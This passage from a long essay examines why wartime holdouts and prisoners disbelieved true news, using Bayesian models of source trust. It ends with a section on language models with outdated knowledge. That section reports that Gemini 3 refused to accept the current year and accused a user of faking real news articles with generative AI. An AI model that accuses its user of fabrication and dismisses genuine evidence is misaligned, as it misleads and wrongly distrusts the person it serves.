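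Steinbach cites estimates that about 10 per cent of the prisoners were hard-core Nazis, 30 per cent were close followers and at most 10 per cent were opponents. The rest went along with whoever had influence in the camp. Many men who called a report propaganda may therefore have privately believed it, as some settlers in Brazil presumably did. By the end of 1944 prisoners were becoming less afraid of the squads, but Germany was also plainly losing the war, so it is hard to tell how many had changed their minds and how many had only started to speak freely.

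There is little evidence of how ordinary prisoners read American newspapers. TRACES's *How German POWs in Iowa Reacted to Nazi Atrocities* reproduces two items from newspapers that prisoners wrote at Camp Algona. In June 1945 they translated a *Des Moines Register* article about the US Army's plan to show films of the concentration camps to 343,000 German prisoners. In July they translated the *Register*'s report on how prisoners at another camp had reacted, and added a reply. The editors seem to have trusted the *Register*'s reporting on fellow Germans, but American censors checked every line of the camp newspapers, so an editor who thought the *Register* was lying could hardly have said so in print.

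German History in Documents and Images' *Report by the American Secret Service* (1945) describes a survey of German civilians in Berlin. Of those who read the American-run *Allgemeine Zeitung*, 91 per cent called it a decent paper, yet 66 per cent said American papers did not print the whole truth. These answers are compatible, because a paper can be accurate in what it prints and still leave things out. Prisoners may have read the *Register* the same way, but this is a guess.

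### The "bone films"

*The Secret and Controversial Attempt to Teach German POWs About Freedom* (Bailey, 2008, HistoryNet) describes a secret programme that the American government began in the summer of 1944 to change the politics of German prisoners of war. In 1945 the government made them watch documentaries about the Nazi camps. Some of them called the documentaries "bone films". Gerhard Hennes, a prisoner whom Bailey quotes, remembered the audience staring in silence, "struggling but unable to believe" what Germans had done.

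Some prisoners responded publicly. At Camp Butner a thousand men burned their German uniforms, and at Eglin Field the prisoners gave $2,371 to American war charities. At Camp Clarinda, 225 men signed a letter condemning the atrocities, which at first only their spokesman had signed. They wrote that such crimes conflicted with the thinking of every German front-line soldier. Placing the blame on other Germans probably made it easier for them to believe what the film showed.

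The gestures are weak evidence of belief, because the men made them in front of captors who controlled their food and their return home. Reactions during the films are also hard to interpret. The army showed the footage to 150 prisoners on Staten Island, New York, on 26 June 1945. Papers Past's *Atrocity Films* (1945), a news report, records no outward sign of revulsion and describes some men laughing and others covering their faces because they refused to look. The official caption in the National WWII Museum's *German POWs viewing footage of German war atrocities* (1945), apparently from the same screening, describes the prisoners as "shocked". A man who covers his eyes may be horrified or ashamed, or he may be refusing to watch what he considers propaganda.

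The best evidence is the army's survey of prisoners just before it sent them home. According to Steinbach, the army questioned more than 27,000 men and compared the majority with special groups, including trainees at Fort Eustis, where it was preparing future democratic leaders. Of those trainees, 94 per cent said they believed the reports of Nazi crimes. Of the majority, a little over a third said they did, about a third called the reports propaganda, and about a third refused to answer.

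Bailey puts disbelief higher, writing that nearly two-thirds of 20,000 departing prisoners refused to believe the reports. This figure probably comes from the same survey and counts the men who gave no answer as disbelievers. Those who did answer split almost evenly, so between about one-third and two-thirds of all the prisoners believed the reports, depending on what the men who gave no answer privately thought.

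Greymouth Evening Star's *War Prisoners* (1946) reports the War Department's own summary, based on a secret ballot of 22,153 prisoners. The department classed 33 per cent as definitely anti-Nazi and pro-democratic, 41 per cent as favourable to democracy, 10 per cent as still militant Nazis, and 16 per cent as unfavourable to America but not strictly Nazi. Asked whether the Jews were responsible for Germany's troubles, 33 per cent answered no, 49 per cent partly and 8 per cent entirely, and 10 per cent declined to answer.

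The department estimated that only 13 per cent had been anti-Nazi and pro-democratic before the programme. But Germany had lost the war in the meantime, which may have changed more minds than the lessons did. Magnes Press' summary of the historian Ron Robin's book *The Barbed-Wire College* concludes that the programme failed overall to make prisoners give up their Nazi beliefs. In their answers, more than half the men still blamed the Jews at least in part, which supports that conclusion.

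Captivity may not have been the main reason prisoners disbelieved the films. PBS's *Concentration Camp* notes that disbelief had been the usual reaction around the world for years, and that many of the soldiers who liberated the camps would not have believed the reports without seeing the camps. Germans at home were also divided. In German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Attitudes toward Collective Guilt* (1946), the American occupation authorities questioned 3,005 people, and 59 per cent agreed that Germany had tortured and murdered millions of helpless Europeans. The question was different, but the result is close to the even split among the prisoners who answered.

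### How prisoners in Hanoi heard about the moon

American prisoners in North Vietnam were eager for any news that their captors had not selected. Their best source was newly captured men, and McCain remembers questioning new arrivals before they had got over the shock of capture. The United States stopped bombing the North in November 1968, and Mike McGrath, a Navy pilot, told HistoryNet that for four years after that no new prisoners came in with news.

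Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the moon on 20 July 1969, during this gap. News 5 Cleveland's *How news of Apollo 11 mission traveled* reports that the prisoner Tom Moe remembered the captors saying the mission had failed. Around the time of the landing, Radio Hanoi taunted Americans for being able to send a man to the moon but not bring their troops home. The prisoners could not be sure whether to believe it.

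In later interviews and articles, the men describe learning the truth in several ways:

- McGrath recalled that someone received a parcel containing a sugar packet with a picture of Armstrong on the moon. He thinks this was in late 1969.
- John Borling, an Air Force pilot, worked his bindings loose during a torture session and found letters in a desk drawer. One had a stamp showing a man on the moon. By his reckoning this was June 1970.
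- Guards pushed a Soviet news agency article under the cell door of Charlie Plumb, another Navy pilot. As he remembered it, the Soviets boasted of bringing back moon samples with an unmanned craft, "unlike the Americans", who had needed a man aboard.
- McCain heard Radio Hanoi play a speech by an American opponent of the war, who complained that President Nixon could put a man on the moon but not end the war. He dates this to years after the landing.

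The prisoners spread such news by tap code, in which a set number of knocks stands for each letter, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Prisoners of War* explains. Borling, for example, tapped "We own the moon."

### Why a slip can be better evidence

Plumb's captors gave him an article to show off a Soviet success. But the boast made sense only if Americans had already been to the moon, and nobody had a reason to make that up to deceive him. The Málaga notice had convinced Martín Cerezo at Baler for a similar reason.

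A likelihood ratio expresses the difference by measuring how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a captor announces an American defeat 90 per cent of the time when one has happened and 60 per cent of the time when none has. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the announcement should hardly change a prisoner's mind. If the captor lets slip news of an American success 5 per cent of the time when one has happened and 0.1 per cent of the time when none has, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50. A remark that a captor rarely makes can therefore be far stronger evidence than one he makes every day.

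The prisoner still has to be sure that the slip is genuine, because a captor could stage one with the kind of trick Onoda learned at Futamata. The captors in Hanoi were unlikely to have done this, because news of an American triumph raised the morale that their broadcasts were meant to lower. For the same reason, Radio Hanoi's taunts about the moon were better evidence than the prisoners thought.

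The items also came from senders with little in common: the American post office, a sugar company, a Soviet news agency and an antiwar speaker. A single forger could hardly have produced them all, especially one who wanted the prisoners to despair.

Accurate news could still mislead prisoners who read too much into it. In late December 1968, the loudspeaker in Jim Warner's cell briefly carried a BBC broadcast by mistake. *From the Moon to Hanoi* (Washington Examiner, 2009) quotes his memory of the one sentence he heard, that American astronauts were the first humans to "come under the gravitational influence of another celestial body". The astronauts, the crew of Apollo 8, flew around the moon without landing, but Warner and his cellmates concluded that Americans had landed and began saluting the moon in front of the guards. They learned of their mistake only when the bombing of 1972 brought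 new prisoners.

Warner's group had only one sentence of a true report from a reliable source, and they filled in the rest with what they hoped had happened. The other prisoners also wanted to believe in the landing. Most were pilots who admired the astronauts, and all had heard President Kennedy promise a landing within the decade, so they could accept a hint on a sugar packet much more easily than a German prisoner could accept a film about his own country's crimes.

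The Hanoi stories come from the men's memories, mostly told decades later, and they don't fit together perfectly. Borling, McGrath and Plumb were all held at the same prison, the "Zoo", so a single sighting might have reached everyone there within days. Either the news spread less well than we would expect given the tap code, or some of the men confuse the moment they became certain with the moment they first heard.

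### Otis Johnson in Times Square

Otis Johnson went to prison at 25 and was released in New York in August 2014, aged 69. The Independent's *Watch a man react to modern technology after 44 years in prison* describes his confusion in Times Square, where people seemed to be talking to themselves. In an interview quoted in Business Insider's *Man released from prison after 44 years is amazed at modern technology*, he recalled looking closer and seeing wires in their ears. He wondered whether everybody had become a CIA agent, the only explanation he could think of.

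Johnson saw something unfamiliar and explained it with what he knew from before prison, when a wire in the ear suggested a secret agent. He had not rejected any news, and nothing in Johnson's account suggests that he resisted the right explanation. He was not defending an older belief, as Nakamura was when he watched the aircraft over Morotai.

In the interview he says of the devices, "iPhones they call them, or something like that". He may have learned the name in prison or only after his walk through Times Square, so the remark is weak evidence of what he knew that day. Even if he had already heard of iPhones, he would not have known from the name alone what people looked like when using them in the street.

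## Was it reasonable to disbelieve?

Likelihood ratios explain why a captor's slip in Hanoi was better evidence than his daily announcements. They can also show when a holdout had good reason to disbelieve and when he should have accepted the news. But a holdout was unsure both whether the war was over and whether the person telling him so was honest.

### One message, worked through

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

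new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds come from the prior probability, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before he gets the evidence. A prior of 1 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

As an illustration with invented numbers, imagine a soldier in the hills who gives 1 per cent to "the war is over" and 50 per cent to "this source is honest". An honest source would tell him the truth. A hostile source would say "over" whatever the truth was, to lure him out. When he hears that the war is over, he should reason like this:

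1. If the war is over, an honest source and a hostile one would both say so, so the probability of the message is 1.
2. If the war is still on, only a hostile source would say it was over, so the probability of the message is 0.5.
3. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.
4. The new odds of peace are 2 to 99, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 101, or about 2 per cent.

He also has to reconsider the source:

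1. An honest source would say "over" only if the war was over, and he gave that a probability of 0.01.
2. A hostile source would say "over" with a probability of 1.
3. The likelihood ratio for honesty is 0.01 ÷ 1 = 0.01.
4. The old odds of honesty were 1 to 1, so the new odds are 1 to 100. That is a probability of 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent.

The message has doubled his belief in peace, but he now has almost no trust in the source.

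If the same source repeats the message, even in a thousand more leaflets, the soldier's probability that the war is over would stay at 2 per cent. The first message ruled out only the case in which the war is on and the source is honest. In every remaining case the source would certainly send the same message again, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Suppose the source adds a detail that is 10,000 times more likely to come from an honest source than from a hostile one, such as the right answer to a question about the soldier's childhood. The table shows all four cases. The numbers in the first four rows are relative weights, and each new piece of evidence multiplies a case's weight by the probability of that evidence in that case.

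| Case | At the start | After "the war is over" | After the same message again | After the private detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over, honest source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| War over, hostile source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| War on, honest source | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| War on, hostile source | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Belief in peace | 2 ÷ 200 = 1% | 2 ÷ 101 ≈ 2% | 2 ÷ 101 ≈ 2% | 10,001 ÷ 10,100 ≈ 99% |
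| Trust in the source | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1% | 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1% | 10,000 ÷ 10,100 ≈ 99% |

The detail contains no information about the war, but it restores the soldier's trust in the source, so he then has to believe the message he had already heard. The Málaga notice had this effect on Martín Cerezo at Baler. The result depends heavily on the strength of the detail. If the detail is 1,000 times more likely when the source is honest than when it is not, the soldier's confidence rises to 91 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent if it is only 100 times more likely.

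### How listeners should judge a source

This calculation is a version of a model that the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival, the philosopher Olsson's model.

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or says yes with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. If h is the listener's prior for the claim and r is his trust in the source, then after the source says yes:

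new belief = h[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ {h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a}

new trust = hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

Bovens and Hartmann usually set a = 0.5, which treats an unreliable source as if it were tossing a coin. For a hostile source that always says "over", a = 1. With h = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the formulas give the 2 per cent and 1 per cent in the table. For a source that tossed a coin, they would give about 3 and 2 per cent, because it would have said "over" only half the time.

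In this model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a source that contradicts itself even once loses all the listener's trust. Martín Cerezo seems to have applied a somewhat similar standard to the first newspapers at Baler when he tore them up. That standard is too strict for newspapers, which often print conflicting reports.

Olsson's model lets a source fall anywhere between always right and always wrong. A listener who thinks a source is usually wrong should treat its statements as evidence for the opposite. Suppose the soldier initially gives peace a 1 per cent probability and has an average trust in the source of two-thirds. Under Olsson's equations, his belief in peace is 2.0 per cent after one message, still 2.0 after the second and 1.4 after the third. By then his trust has fallen to about 41 per cent, so he counts each new message that the war is over as a slight sign that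 it is still on. This resembles Onoda's habit of taking each new appeal as proof that the enemy was growing desperate.

But the soldier has now counted the claim's implausibility against the source more than once. As Merdes and colleagues point out, people usually apply Olsson's model to one message at a time and carry over only the latest levels of belief and trust to the next. The soldier distrusts the source because its first message was implausible, uses that distrust to discount the second message, and then trusts the source even less for repeating the claim.

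He could make the same mistake in the worked example. If he judged each message separately using only his latest two percentages, his trust would fall from 1 per cent to about 1 in 5,000 after the second message and 1 in 250,000 after the third. The private detail would bring him to only about 2 per cent, when it should have brought him to 99. In this way, holdouts who had dismissed many appeals may have become harder to convince, even when each dismissal seemed sensible to them.

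Considering all the messages together avoids the double counting, but Merdes and colleagues show that the listener's first guess about the source's honesty then keeps its influence however many reports he hears. They conclude that neither approach fully explains how to learn whom to trust.

In both models, the listener judges a source by what it says. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should then think a flat Earth very slightly more likely than before, and trust the speaker less. People do reason like this in experiments, and some philosophers consider it rational. The problem is that the listener judges the speaker against an uncertain belief as if he knew it was true.

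Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compared ways of judging the quality of evidence using computer simulations in which a listener received ten reports from a single source. Listeners who kept adjusting their trust ended up about as accurate as those who trusted the source at 66 per cent throughout. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, reported that listeners who adjusted their trust even did somewhat worse when the source was reliable. Listeners who began with mild trust also could not recognise a consistent liar, because all his reports agreed with each other. The holdouts had the opposite problem, since they began by distrusting honest sources.

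Comparing a source's past reports with what happened is a safer way to judge it. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine living on an alien planet where news stations reported which of two policies was better. Some stations were usually right, some random and some usually wrong, while others were biased towards one policy. People generally learned which stations to trust when they found out the right answer afterwards. When the feedback was less certain, they still learned but struggled to detect bias. They also began by assuming a station was helpful, unlike a soldier reading an enemy leaflet.

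On Lubang, Onoda could check very little of what he read against events, but he had almost thirty years' experience of how the islanders treated Japanese soldiers.

### Protecting the main belief

Onoda's forgers and Martín Cerezo's bamboo ship were auxiliary hypotheses, assumptions that let each man keep his main belief despite contrary evidence. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that such assumptions can be rational. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams proposed an unseen planet instead of giving up the theory, and observers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and died believing in it. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the oddity.

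Evidence usually contradicts a combination of beliefs. News of peace, for example, contradicts the combination "the war is on and this source is honest". If h is now the belief that the war is on and a is the belief that the source is honest, the formula Gershman uses is:

new h = h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × h)

For the soldier in the table, this gives a probability of war of 0.99 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.495), or 98 per cent, and leaves 2 per cent for peace, as before. He stops trusting the source because he was much less sure of it than of the war. If he had been 99 per cent sure of both, he would have ended up about 50 per cent sure that the war was on.

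The formula applies only if the replacement assumption makes the evidence almost certain. "The enemy printed this" does that for a leaflet, but a forger would find it difficult to produce years of radio without a mistake. If a forger has an even chance of getting through any one year without an obvious slip, the chance of seven such years in a row is 1 in 128, and the soldier's belief in peace should rise from 2 per cent to about 57. After fourteen years it should be over 99 per cent. Onoda and Kozuka had their radio for either seven or fourteen years before Kozuka died, depending on whether HistoryNet or Barnett has the date right.

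Gershman argues that resistance to evidence does not by itself show that people are irrational. He does not claim that people who protect their beliefs are rational, and he accepts that wishful thinking could explain many of the same cases.

### How sure a man had to be

A holdout also had to decide what to do, and for that he had to weigh the cost of a mistake. Let L be the loss from surrendering while the war goes on, B the gain from surrendering once it is over, and p his belief that it is over. Compared with staying where he is:

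1. Surrender has an expected gain of p × B.
2. It has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L.
3. He should surrender if p × B is larger than (1 − p) × L.
4. Rearranged, he should surrender if p is larger than L ÷ (L + B).

If L is nine times B, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent. The soldier should stay hidden if the news is 2 per cent likely to be true and come out if it is 99 per cent likely. A private detail would have been just enough to justify coming out if it was about 890 times more likely to appear in a message from an honest source than in one from a dishonest source.

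Two men with the same belief can therefore reasonably act differently. Yokoi believed that the war was over but expected the Japanese army to execute him as a deserter. B may have been negative for him, in which case no amount of confidence in the peace would have justified coming out. Onoda told the Japanese ambassador he had reasoned that if the islanders let a Japanese man camp alone, the chance of peace was about 99 per cent. If he was that sure when he met Suzuki, he could justify staying in the hills only if L was at least 99 times B. More likely, he was not weighing the odds of peace by then and wanted an order releasing him from duty.

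A holdout who thinks only of himself also sets the threshold too high. On Lubang, surrender would have ended the danger to the islanders, so B should have included their lives. A holdout could also stop fighting without surrendering. A man who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the war had ended might reasonably stay hidden, but he would need to be much surer that it was continuing before he shot a farmer.

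### Can knowledge justify ignoring evidence?

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a puzzle about evidence in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. For a holdout it would run like this:

1. I know that the war is still on.
2. Any evidence that it is over must therefore be misleading, because it is evidence against something true.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
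4. So I can disregard anything that suggests the war is over.

The steps look sound, but the conclusion would let anyone who knew something ignore all evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of someone who knows that his car is in the car park. His reliable colleague Doug then reports seeing a car just like it towed away. By the same argument, the owner could dismiss the report, a call from the towing company and even the empty parking space.

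Harman replied that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. The owner knew where his car was, but he may no longer know it after hearing Doug's report. If so, he also no longer knows that the report is misleading, so he has no grounds for ignoring it. *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* calls this the standard response and summarizes it as the view that knowledge is defeasible, meaning that a person can lose it by getting strong enough evidence against it.

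A person can still avoid this reply by refusing to look at the evidence, so that it never changes what he knows. Martín Cerezo did this for a time when he refused to read any more newspapers. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* contrasts such refusals with the strong intuition that ignoring evidence is always wrong, and quotes David Hume's remark that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

The holdouts were in a weaker position than the car owner, because what they believed was false and so they could not know it. A Japanese soldier could know on 1 August 1945 that the war was on. By October he only thought he knew it, and he could not have felt the difference. What he had known in August also gave him a little less reason each day to believe that the war was still on.

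### Echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside information. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from some relevant sources. In an echo chamber, they may hear from those sources but have already learned to distrust anyone outside the group. Members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and to belong they must share certain core beliefs, including the beliefs that discredit outsiders. Nguyen draws on research into American conservative talk radio and sees a close parallel with standard accounts of how cults indoctrinate their members.

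New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members have already heard that outsiders will say such things. The twenty men in the tunnel on Corregidor were in a bubble, and a single newspaper brought them out. The kachigumi closely fit Nguyen's description of an echo chamber. They said that people who accepted the defeat were traitors, so each document those people circulated looked like more treachery.

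The soldiers' cases fit the echo chamber explanation less well. Onoda, Shimada and Kozuka treated Akatsu's departure as a betrayal and discounted his message, as members of an echo chamber would. But Onoda still evaded the searchers after he lost Kozuka in October 1972 and had no group left. He did begin to doubt within months, though he also received new evidence in that time. At Baler, some soldiers believed Aguilar while their lieutenant did not, so the garrison never fully agreed on whom to trust.

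Nguyen also explains why agreement inside a group can be weak evidence. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and grows more confident with each one. The extra copies give him no new evidence, and ten neighbours in Brazil provided no more evidence than one if they were all repeating the same man's story.

Computer simulations suggest that such divisions can form even among people who want only the truth. A 2024 study by Hahn and colleagues found that simulated people who judged sources by what they said sometimes split into groups with opposite and extreme beliefs. Communication made this more common, and larger networks made it worse. The simulations did not include threats against people who disagreed, which clearly mattered in Brazil.

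Nguyen thinks some people in echo chambers are not fully to blame for their beliefs. We all have to rely on other people for most of what we know, and someone who grew up among the wrong people can reason carefully and still end up further from the truth. This is some defence for Onoda, who was 22 when he left Futamata, but a weaker one for the beliefs he built up himself over the following decades.

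### The case for the holdouts

An enemy who wanted to lure soldiers out had good reason to forge an order, and the holdouts had seen related kinds of deception. Futamata taught its students to give false information if they were captured. Yokoi's comrades on Guam saw a man who looked Japanese just before someone shot at them from behind. At Baler, the besiegers sent captured Spaniards to talk to the garrison. This doesn't prove that anyone forged an order to Onoda or Martín Cerezo, but a starting trust of 50 per cent was not absurdly low.

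A man who expected to die if he trusted a false message could also reasonably demand much better evidence than he would need to believe the same news at home.

Many messages were also weak evidence, even though they were true. The senders tended to repeat them when they should have let the men question someone or get an answer to a private question. A soldier who heard the same unverifiable claim ten times was right to find the tenth no more convincing than the first. The searchers and besiegers therefore deserve some of the blame for how long the disbelief lasted.

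### The case against them

Evidence can overcome a low prior, such as 1 per cent. But Onoda decided that Japan would never surrender while a single Japanese remained alive. This gave a surrender with survivors a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

He should also have come to expect, as the years passed, that the war was over, even if nobody had sent him a message. If he had given the war just a 10 per cent chance of ending in any one year, the chance that it was still going on after 27 years would have been about 6 per cent (0.9 to the power of 27).

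Treating separate messages as one was another serious mistake. Suppose ten sources tell the soldier that the war is over, and he thinks each one has an independent 50 per cent chance of being honest. If the war is still on, all ten must be hostile, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. His odds of peace therefore rise to 1,024 to 99, or about 91 per cent, which is above the surrender threshold even though he had no great trust in any of the sources.

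If he is certain that one enemy controls all ten messages, he learns nothing from them and stays at 1 per cent. Even if he gives that idea only a 50 per cent chance, he reaches just 2 per cent. So the holdouts were right to take the idea of a single enemy seriously, and the number of messages alone does not refute them. But they should have found it less likely as the sources became more varied, because an enemy who could control three families in Japan, the Japanese press and foreign radio had probably won the war.

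The holdouts also rarely said beforehand what would change their minds. Under Bayes' rule, a person cannot expect every possible result to support his belief, because that belief must equal the average of the beliefs he might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose Onoda was 60 per cent sure that the broadcasts were forged, and thought he had an even chance of catching a mistake. If a mistake would have made him 80 per cent sure, then finding none should have lowered him to 40, because the average of 80 and 40 is 60. Onoda instead took mistakes in the leaflet as proof of forgery, and when he found none in the radio broadcasts, he took that as proof that the forgers were skilled. He could have replied that they had improved since 1945, but he had no evidence for that further assumption.

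Even a test chosen in advance is useful only if the person who set it accepts the result, which Martín Cerezo did not do with the *Uranus*.

### Onoda

Onoda's disbelief was reasonable in autumn 1945 but became unreasonable later, assuming his memoir describes what he really thought. The islanders' note came from people his group had robbed, and he could not authenticate General Yamashita's order. The errors in the leaflet were a poor reason to reject it, but he had good reason to wait for better evidence.

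The letters and photographs of February 1952 should have made Onoda unsure enough to stop raiding farms and look for a safe way to check. He did not have to believe the letters at once, because Akatsu could have given the enemy some family details. But by the late 1960s at the latest, after he had listened to ordinary radio for years, his theory was no longer reasonable, because no enemy had an evident reason to edit a whole country's news for two men on Lubang.

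Onoda reasoned much better after Kozuka's death. He noticed how Japanese and Filipinos treated each other, and later decided in advance what it would mean if the islanders left Suzuki alone. He could have tried something similar years earlier by leaving the farmers in peace for a few months and seeing whether anyone still hunted him.

If Onoda secretly knew the war was over, as Tsuda suspected, he was only pretending to disbelieve, so there was no disbelief to judge reasonable or unreasonable. Even on the kindest reading of his memoir, he was responsible for acting as if he were certain when other people's lives were at stake.

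### Martín Cerezo

For most of the siege, Martín Cerezo had better reason than Onoda to doubt the news. He was wrong for months, while Onoda was wrong for decades. Until the end of 1898, nearly all the news he received came from the besiegers shooting at his church, from their prisoners or from people with a grudge against the garrison, and some of it was only half true.

Olmedo's visit in February 1899 is harder to judge. Martín Cerezo had some reason to doubt an officer without a uniform, but no reason to treat that doubt as final. He could have tested it by sending Olmedo back to Manila with a private question. Instead he refused, and left no way for any messenger to convince him.

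His response to the *Uranus* at the end of May was unreasonable, because he would presumably have found the idea of a bamboo ship ridiculous the day before. He should also have needed less persuading to surrender. With only a few tins of sardines left, he could not hold the church much longer whether or not Spain was still at war, so he had much less to lose by trusting Aguilar.

Martín Cerezo changed his mind within days, without help. He reread newspapers he had dismissed as forgeries and accepted what they reported, even though it made his last months of resistance pointless. But he had two prisoners shot the day before he changed his mind. Onoda also reread the papers that searchers left him, but for most of his time on Lubang he read them for messages from Tokyo.

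## Do language models with outdated knowledge make the same mistakes?

Onoda interpreted the newspapers on Lubang according to what he had believed about the war when he left Japan in December 1944. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, also rely on information that ends at some date. In 2025 and 2026 several of them rejected true news, and some of the reasons in their answers resemble Onoda's.

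A developer trains a language model on an enormous amount of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the text well. The developer then fixes the parameters, so the model has no information of its own about anything after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Developers could keep training it on new text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is impractical for large models and can damage what a model has already learned.

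Instead, developers usually supply news through retrieval, giving the model documents or search results to read while it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so what the model learned in training can disagree with the retrieved text. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Saying that a model "believes" or "suspects" something is shorthand for what it writes.

### Three dates for one model

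Pęzik and colleagues measured when the knowledge of several dozen models actually ends. A language model wrote about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events, roughly seven a week. The same model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's scores suddenly dropped.

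They compared these dates with each developer's declared cutoff and with the date the model gave. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drop or drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
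| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The models tended to give too early a date for their own cutoff. Of the 23 whose developers had declared one, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer's, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one.

One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains much less text about the last few months before the cutoff than about earlier periods. A model may therefore place its cutoff too early. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 may have a different cause. That was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so the newer model may be repeating a date that appears widely on the web. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the newer model's developer may have trained it to be very cautious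 about what it claims to know, or that it is bad at assessing itself.

Even the cutoff date that a developer states can be misleading. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from the American AI research institute Ai2, describes a study that gave models dated versions of the same documents and measured how well the models predicted each one. On many subjects, the models' knowledge was considerably older than the stated cutoff. A recent copy of the web still contains many old pages, and the software that removes near-duplicates does not always keep the newest version. Claude Sonnet 4's scores suggest something similar. Its average score fell by about a quarter after February 2023, nearly two years before its developer's stated cutoff, and almost to zero after December 2024.

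A model can also make the opposite error, if it has learned to say that it lacks information it has. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff, and warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

### Why the present seems close to the cutoff

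A language model has no clock, so many chatbots get the date from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user. Without a date, a model has only its training text to go on, where the latest events look current.

A model with no other clue to the date could still make a better guess than that no time has passed since its training cutoff. If a developer releases a model six months after its cutoff and people use it for a year, conversations take place between six and 18 months after the cutoff, or 12 months on average, so the model should guess that about a year has passed. If it instead assumes that no time has passed, and also puts its cutoff nine months too early, as Claude Sonnet 4 did by its developer's reckoning, it will be wrong by 21 months on average.

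In April 2025, a user posted an example on a Google developer forum, in the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. Gemini 2.5 had come across dates in 2025 while helping with a script. In its notes, it described them as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's computer. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised at once for its error but then repeated it, writing that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

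### Karpathy and Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried it shortly before. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review, quotes his account of what happened when he told the model that the year was 2025.

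The model refused to believe Karpathy and kept suggesting that he was trying to trick it or playing an elaborate joke. When he showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, it said they were all fake, accused him of making them with generative AI, and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. It also pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of Google image results as proof that an AI had produced them.

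Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right.

The search results presumably contained much the same news as the articles he had shown it, but he had no control over them. A user who wanted to fool the model could paste in a forged article much more easily than he could forge search results, so the model was right to give the search results more weight. Ito and Minagawa used a similar check on Guam when they asked their relatives questions of their own choosing. Unlike Martín Cerezo, who did not accept the evidence of the *Uranus*, Gemini accepted the result of its search.

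Its reasons for rejecting the earlier evidence were much worse. Almost any image contains some odd detail, so finding one is very weak evidence of forgery. Onoda had searched General Yamashita's leaflet for odd details in the same way.

Karpathy added that he may have had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model was relying on information from its developer as well as its training, and it would have had some reason to trust that information over a stranger's claim. His account also covers only one conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

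### Real news treated as fiction

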